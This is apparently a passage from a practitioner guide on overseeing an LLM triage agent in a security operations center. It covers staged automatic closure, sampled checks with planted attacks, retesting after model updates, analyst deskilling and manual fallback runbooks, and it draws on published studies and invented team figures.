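The figure of 750 comes from the earlier cost comparison. If a review costs $8, a miss costs $2,000 and reviewers catch 83% of misses, reviewing pays for itself only if more than 8 / (0.83 × 2,000) = 0.48% of benign verdicts are wrong. By the rule of three, about 620 verdicts without a miss would show that the error rate is below 0.48%. Because the checkers overlook 17% of misses, the team needs about 750. If the team hides the verdict on a random tenth of its phishing reports, it will reach 750 in about a month.

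The shadow run suggests which emails could qualify. Of 7,364 benign verdicts, 28 were wrong, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at 0.52%, slightly too high to qualify. Excluding emails that ask for a reply or a payment and contain no link, 7 of 7,244 were wrong, and the upper bound falls to 0.18%. The excluded emails therefore stay at the drafts stage, where the routing table already puts them, and only the others can move towards automatic closure.

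The head of security approves the last step because that person is accountable for attacks that get through. Neither the vendor nor the engineer who maintains the agent should make that decision. Moving a class back should be much easier, and any analyst on duty can do it without a meeting. An unnecessary step back adds some hours of review, but the company may lose an account if the step comes too late.

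A team can return to approving each of the agent's verdicts only if it still has enough people. Reviewing every benign phishing verdict, for example, takes 35 hours of staff time a day. The team should withdraw the agent from a class if the agent keeps failing there after repairs, or if checking its work takes longer than doing the work.

The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a similar sequence, which Ponduru recommends for software agents in general. The agent first replays old cases, then works in an isolated test system, then takes a small share of live work, and gets wider use only after an independent review. Before starting, the team writes down the conditions for going back.

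### An agent tuned to miss nothing

An agent can pass every test and still do worse on later cases. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) measured this in *REFINE*, using alerts from a large company's security operations center (SOC). For each of four kinds of alert, they tuned an agent's written instructions until it missed none of the attacks among 100 past alerts, then tried the instructions on 150 later ones.

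A language model first reads the 100 alerts with the analysts' decisions and writes the agent's instructions. The agent then works through small batches of alerts, with priority given to attacks it missed, and the model revises the instructions to correct the errors. The system picks the most accurate version that misses no attack among the 100 alerts. If no version meets that condition, people continue to handle the alerts.

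| Kind of alert | Attacks among the 150 later alerts | Recall on later alerts, untuned agent | Recall on later alerts, tuned agent | Harmless later alerts the tuned agent could close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 97.7% | 100% | 34% |
| Host-Process (suspicious programs on a computer) | 60 | 77.3% | 80.7% | 76% |
| NTLM-Hash (access to stored password data) | 19 | 82.7% | 100% | 47% |
| PROC2_HEYE (contact with an attacker's server) | 5 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

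(The recall figures are averages of three runs. The last column follows from the published averages.)

The instructions failed on Host-Process alerts, where the agent missed about 12 of the 60 attacks. To judge such an alert, the agent has to work out whether a chain of programs and commands makes sense on that computer. The only explanation Chen and colleagues give for the failure is overfitting, which means that the instructions fit the past alerts too closely. Their figures support this, since tuning raised recall from 81% to 100% on the past attacks, which the model had already seen, but only from 77% to 81% on the later ones.

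The other three scores are perfect, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. An agent that catches all of 5 attacks could still have a miss rate of up to 45%, and one that catches all of 19 could have a miss rate of up to 15%. Phishing had enough attacks for a useful estimate, but the agent escalated about two-thirds of the harmless emails. The agent was also graded against the analysts' everyday decisions, so if an analyst had wrongly closed an attack, the agent was marked correct for closing it too.

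The agent failed more safely on the NTLM-Hash alerts. After tuning, it could close about 90% of the harmless past alerts but only 47% of the later ones. Most of the later harmless alerts (88%) came from programs that hadn't appeared before, such as new security software. The agent escalated many of them, which took up analysts' time but let no attack through.

Chen and colleagues propose two triggers for retuning an agent in use, though they tested neither. The first is finding a missed attack in a sample of alerts the agent has closed, which starts a new round of tuning immediately. The second is a statistically significant fall in accuracy, for example to more than two standard deviations below its recent average.

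The accuracy trigger wouldn't have worked for the Host-Process alerts, because accuracy rose from 76% on the past alerts to 78% on the later ones even though recall fell by a fifth. The trigger would have fired for NTLM-Hash, where the agent missed no attacks. A team therefore can't rely on overall accuracy to reveal missed attacks and needs to look for them among the closed cases.

Each new round of tuning uses only recent alerts, because old answers can become wrong. For example, contact with a hostile address may need no response once the firewall blocks that address. But instructions tuned this way may fail on an older kind of attack that the previous version caught. A team can avoid this by keeping its old attacks as a test set and removing only those whose correct answer has changed.

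### Checking a sample of what the agent closes

Suppose the invented team let the agent close all of its roughly 263 benign phishing verdicts a day. With a recall of 95%, the lowest that the pass mark allows, 1.5 of these would be missed attacks. If the team checks a share *p* of the closed cases and the checkers catch a share *s* of the errors, then

misses found per day = 1.5 × *p* × *s*.

If checkers catch 83% of errors, checking 5% of the cases, or 13 a day, finds one miss about every 16 days. Checking 20%, or 53 a day, finds one about every four days. At eight minutes each, the checks take a little under two hours a day at 5% and about seven hours at 20%.

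The 83% applies only if checkers don't see the agent's verdict. In Microsoft's trial, the figure for analysts who did see it was 54%, and at that rate a 5% sample would find only one miss every 25 days. The team should therefore mix the sampled emails into the ordinary queue without showing the agent's verdict.

When a check finds a miss, the team treats it as an attack in progress and searches the closed cases for others from the same campaign. In a 5% sample, each miss found represents about 24 that the agent has made. But one miss doesn't show that the agent has got worse. If every miss triggered retuning, as Chen and colleagues propose, the invented team would retune an unchanged agent every 16 days, or every four days if it checked more cases. The trigger suits their standard of no misses, which the invented agent has never met.

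A limit on the number of misses found in four weeks works better. If the agent hasn't changed, a 5% sample will turn up five or more misses in only about 3% of four-week periods. For a 20% sample, the equivalent limit is 13. The last column of the table shows the team's chance of noticing a doubled miss rate within four weeks using limits like these.

| Daily check (invented team) | Closed cases to review | Real misses found | Chance of noticing a doubled miss rate |
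|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 13 | One every 16 days | 27% |
| Random 20% | 53 | One every 4 days | 64% |
| By risk: all 4 payment or reply requests and 9 random others | 13 | About one a day | 99% if all kinds of miss double, almost none if only the others do |
| Ten planted attacks given to the agent | 0 | None | About 90% |

If three-quarters of the misses are again emails with no link that ask for a reply or a payment, sampling by risk finds about 15 times as many misses as a random 5% for the same work. The team learns very little about other emails this way. To estimate the overall miss rate, the team also has to weight the results, because a miss among the fully checked requests represents far fewer undetected misses than one among the nine other emails.

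The team can measure the agent with planted attacks without using a reviewer's time, because it already knows the answers. The weakness of planted attacks is that they resemble attacks the team has seen before.

Only the random sample can reveal a kind of miss that nobody expected, and it does so slowly. If an analyst handled the payment and reply requests, the agent would close about 259 other emails a day, and roughly 0.4 of those would be misses. A 5% sample would find one miss about every two months. The invented team should keep that sample, add ten planted attacks a day and rely mainly on those for early warning.

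### Why an update reopens the test

All of these figures apply to one version of the agent. A new model, prompt or data source can change its verdicts, even if nobody meant to change them. In one tuning run that Chen and colleagues describe, a single revision of the instructions raised accuracy from 56% to 86% on the past NTLM-Hash alerts, but it also made the agent miss two of the eight attacks, when the previous version had missed none.

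An update can also undo what analysts have learnt. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with the assembly-line game and its AI adviser, Marvin, whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 objects. Workers did better if the new version made no new kinds of error, but if it made new kinds, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had never improved.

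Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

*C* = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

Researchers trained classifiers on 200 records and then on 5,000. For predicting deaths in hospital, the version trained on 5,000 records was clearly better overall, but it correctly classified only 40% of the cases that the earlier version had got right (*C* = 0.40).

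Language models differ greatly from those small classifiers, but updating them causes similar losses. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models judge the relevance of search results, changing the model but keeping the prompts fixed. On one dataset, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human judges from 56% to 36% under one prompt and raised it from 39% to 45% under another. Updating Gemini Flash Lite improved agreement, but the newer model misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older one had judged correctly.

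The team has to rerun its cases after a model update because it can't reliably predict which ones the update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared several possible warning signs, including the new model's confidence and the difference between the old and new models' outputs. No sign was the best for every task and update. Most of them also require access to a model's internal values, which vendors of closed models don't provide.

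Here is an invented result for the 840 malicious emails from the shadow run.

| Attacks missed (invented) | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with no link that ask for a reply or a payment | 21 | 4 |
| Other emails | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 28 | 20 |

The new version misses fewer attacks overall, but the number that nobody sees would more than double, because an analyst judges the emails in the first row while the others would close automatically. The new version would still meet the mark for automatic closure, but before switching, the team should find out what the newly missed emails have in common and change its routing rules.

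Some changes come without notice. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects a system's behaviour. This includes changes to safety filters or routing that leave the model itself untouched. In a small manual test reported in *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They suspect a hidden change, but a model's output also varies by chance. The invented team can rerun 50 stored cases every night and investigate when more verdicts change than usual.

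### A short retest procedure

1. The team records what changed, with the exact versions, and keeps the old version available.
2. It reruns its stored cases, including every attack the old version missed. It runs each case several times, as Chishti and colleagues did, because the same input can produce different results. If the original logs are gone, the agent uses saved search results, and the team sets aside any case where the new version asks for a search that nobody saved.
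3. It lists every changed verdict and counts new misses and new false alarms separately. A person reads each case that went from right to wrong.
4. The new version works fresh cases in a shadow run until it meets the pass marks for the stage that the class has reached.
5. The team corrects the reliability sheet and the routing rules, and analysts study the changed cases.
6. Whoever approved the class's current stage approves the switch. The old version stays ready for a month.

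*RADE* (2026) recommends the same combination of fixed and fresh cases, and measures drift as the share of cases whose outcome changes between versions. This helps reviewers find cases to check, but the measure also counts improvements, and it misses reports that get worse without a change in verdict.

Step 5 matters partly because people tend to assume that updates help. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent in a simple computer game and then compared its old and new versions. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the two versions in a situation where they differed most chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 42% for those who saw them in the situation they had just corrected. The participants weren't security analysts, but showing a manager the cases that changed most takes little effort and is probably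 better than showing a few typical ones.

A common shortcut is to try the new version on a small share of live work. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends an offline test and then a release to 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours. For the invented team, 10% of phishing reports over two days is 60 emails, about six of them malicious. This could reveal crashes or a flood of false alarms but almost nothing about missed attacks, because a version that misses one attack in ten would still have a 53% chance of catching all six.

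*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes its tests again. That is sensible if the provider has already switched the model. For a planned update, the old version can keep working while the new one runs in shadow. If the provider withdraws the old version before the test is complete, people take that class of work back.

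### Keeping the skill to work by hand

People can check an agent, or replace it when it fails, only if they can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

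The review points out that the study had no randomised control group and covered two short periods in one country. The patients may have differed, or detection may already have been falling. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises interpreting the result cautiously.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors found more with AI but had no significant lasting gain or loss after it was withdrawn.

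This is good evidence against a large and inevitable loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The trial's margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%. AI also didn't significantly change what they found while they were using it, so they may never have depended on it much.

Analysts may be at greater risk of deskilling than these doctors, because an agent takes over the searching in a SOC, while a doctor still moves the camera and examines the bowel as the AI marks spots. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as a loss of competence through reduced independent practice, and automatic closure removes that practice for most phishing reports. No study has measured deskilling in a SOC. The invented team's analysts still work 100 server malware alerts a day by hand, so they would keep their general skills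 longer than their knowledge of phishing.

Regular unaided work is the obvious precaution, and the sample check can provide it. The 5% sample contains about 92 emails a week, or 11 or 12 for each of eight analysts. Analysts who work these without the agent's evidence get practice and can also find errors the agent made by searching in the wrong place. The team should mix in some past attacks, because almost all the sampled emails will be harmless.

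If this takes 15 minutes an email instead of eight, the extra time is about 11 hours a week, or $33,500 a year at $60 an hour. To estimate the benefit, suppose the agent is out of service for two days a year and analysts who haven't practised catch 21% fewer attacks than the Microsoft control group, which caught 79%. They would miss about five more of the 30 malicious emails each day, or ten more a year, which would cost $20,000.

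So outages alone wouldn't justify the practice at these prices. It would also have to prevent about seven more missed attacks a year, for example by improving judgement of payment requests or exposing errors in the agent's searches. That seems achievable, but the benefit is a guess. If it proved smaller, the team could have analysts work half of the sample unaided.

### Working without the agent

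The team needs a written procedure for when the agent stops working or nobody can trust it. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* lists what the procedure should contain. The table applies that list to the invented team.

| Item | Invented team's entry |
|---|---|
| When to start | The agent is unavailable for 5 minutes, more than half of its runs fail for 15 minutes, or it calls 3 of the day's 10 planted attacks benign |
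| Manual steps | Stop automatic closure, then work the cases in the order below, with instructions for each lookup |
| Access | Analysts' own logins to the mail, log and reputation tools, tested every month |
| Contacts | The duty manager, the agent's engineer and the vendor, each with a backup |
| Expected times | 15 minutes a case, with a forecast of the backlog every two hours |
| When to return | The stored cases give the same verdicts as before the failure, and the duty manager approves |

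The first two starting conditions follow AWS's examples. They would not catch an agent that runs normally but gives wrong verdicts, so the invented team adds a condition based on planted attacks. An agent with a 5% miss rate would miss three in ten planted attacks by chance about four times a year, which is a tolerable number of false alarms. If this condition is met, the team also reopens the cases the agent has closed since its last good result.

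The agent normally handles 452 phishing reports and sign-ins a day, which would take 113 hours by hand, so the team can't review them all and has to prioritize. Analysts should start with payment requests and sign-ins to powerful accounts. After that, an analyst can spend an hour checking four phishing reports and find 0.4 attacks on average, or checking four sign-ins and find 0.08. Phishing reports should therefore come next, unless missing a malicious sign-in does more than five times as much harm as missing a phishing attack. Analysts can treat copies of the same email as one case. Cases that nobody reaches stay open and marked as unreviewed.

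AWS also warns against steps that only one or two people know, and recommends a copy of the procedure that on-call staff can open offline. Every three months the team should talk through the steps without carrying them out, which reveals outdated phone numbers and missing instructions. Twice a year the team should run a full drill in which people do the manual work outside the live system.

For its drill, the invented team switches off access to the agent in a test system and gives each of its eight analysts two hours to work eight stored cases. Of the 64 cases, 20 are attacks. The analysts have to find the procedure, log in to each tool, reach the backup contact and decide the cases. An observer, who did not help write the procedure, notes where the analysts get stuck, and the team corrects those steps within a week.

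The team compares the analysts' recall and minutes per case with the figures it recorded before it introduced the agent. One drill can reveal only a large decline, because a team that catches 16 of 20 attacks could have a true recall between about 56% and 94%. Adding the results of the weekly unaided work gives a better estimate. If recall has clearly fallen, analysts should do more cases by hand before the team lets the agent close more cases.
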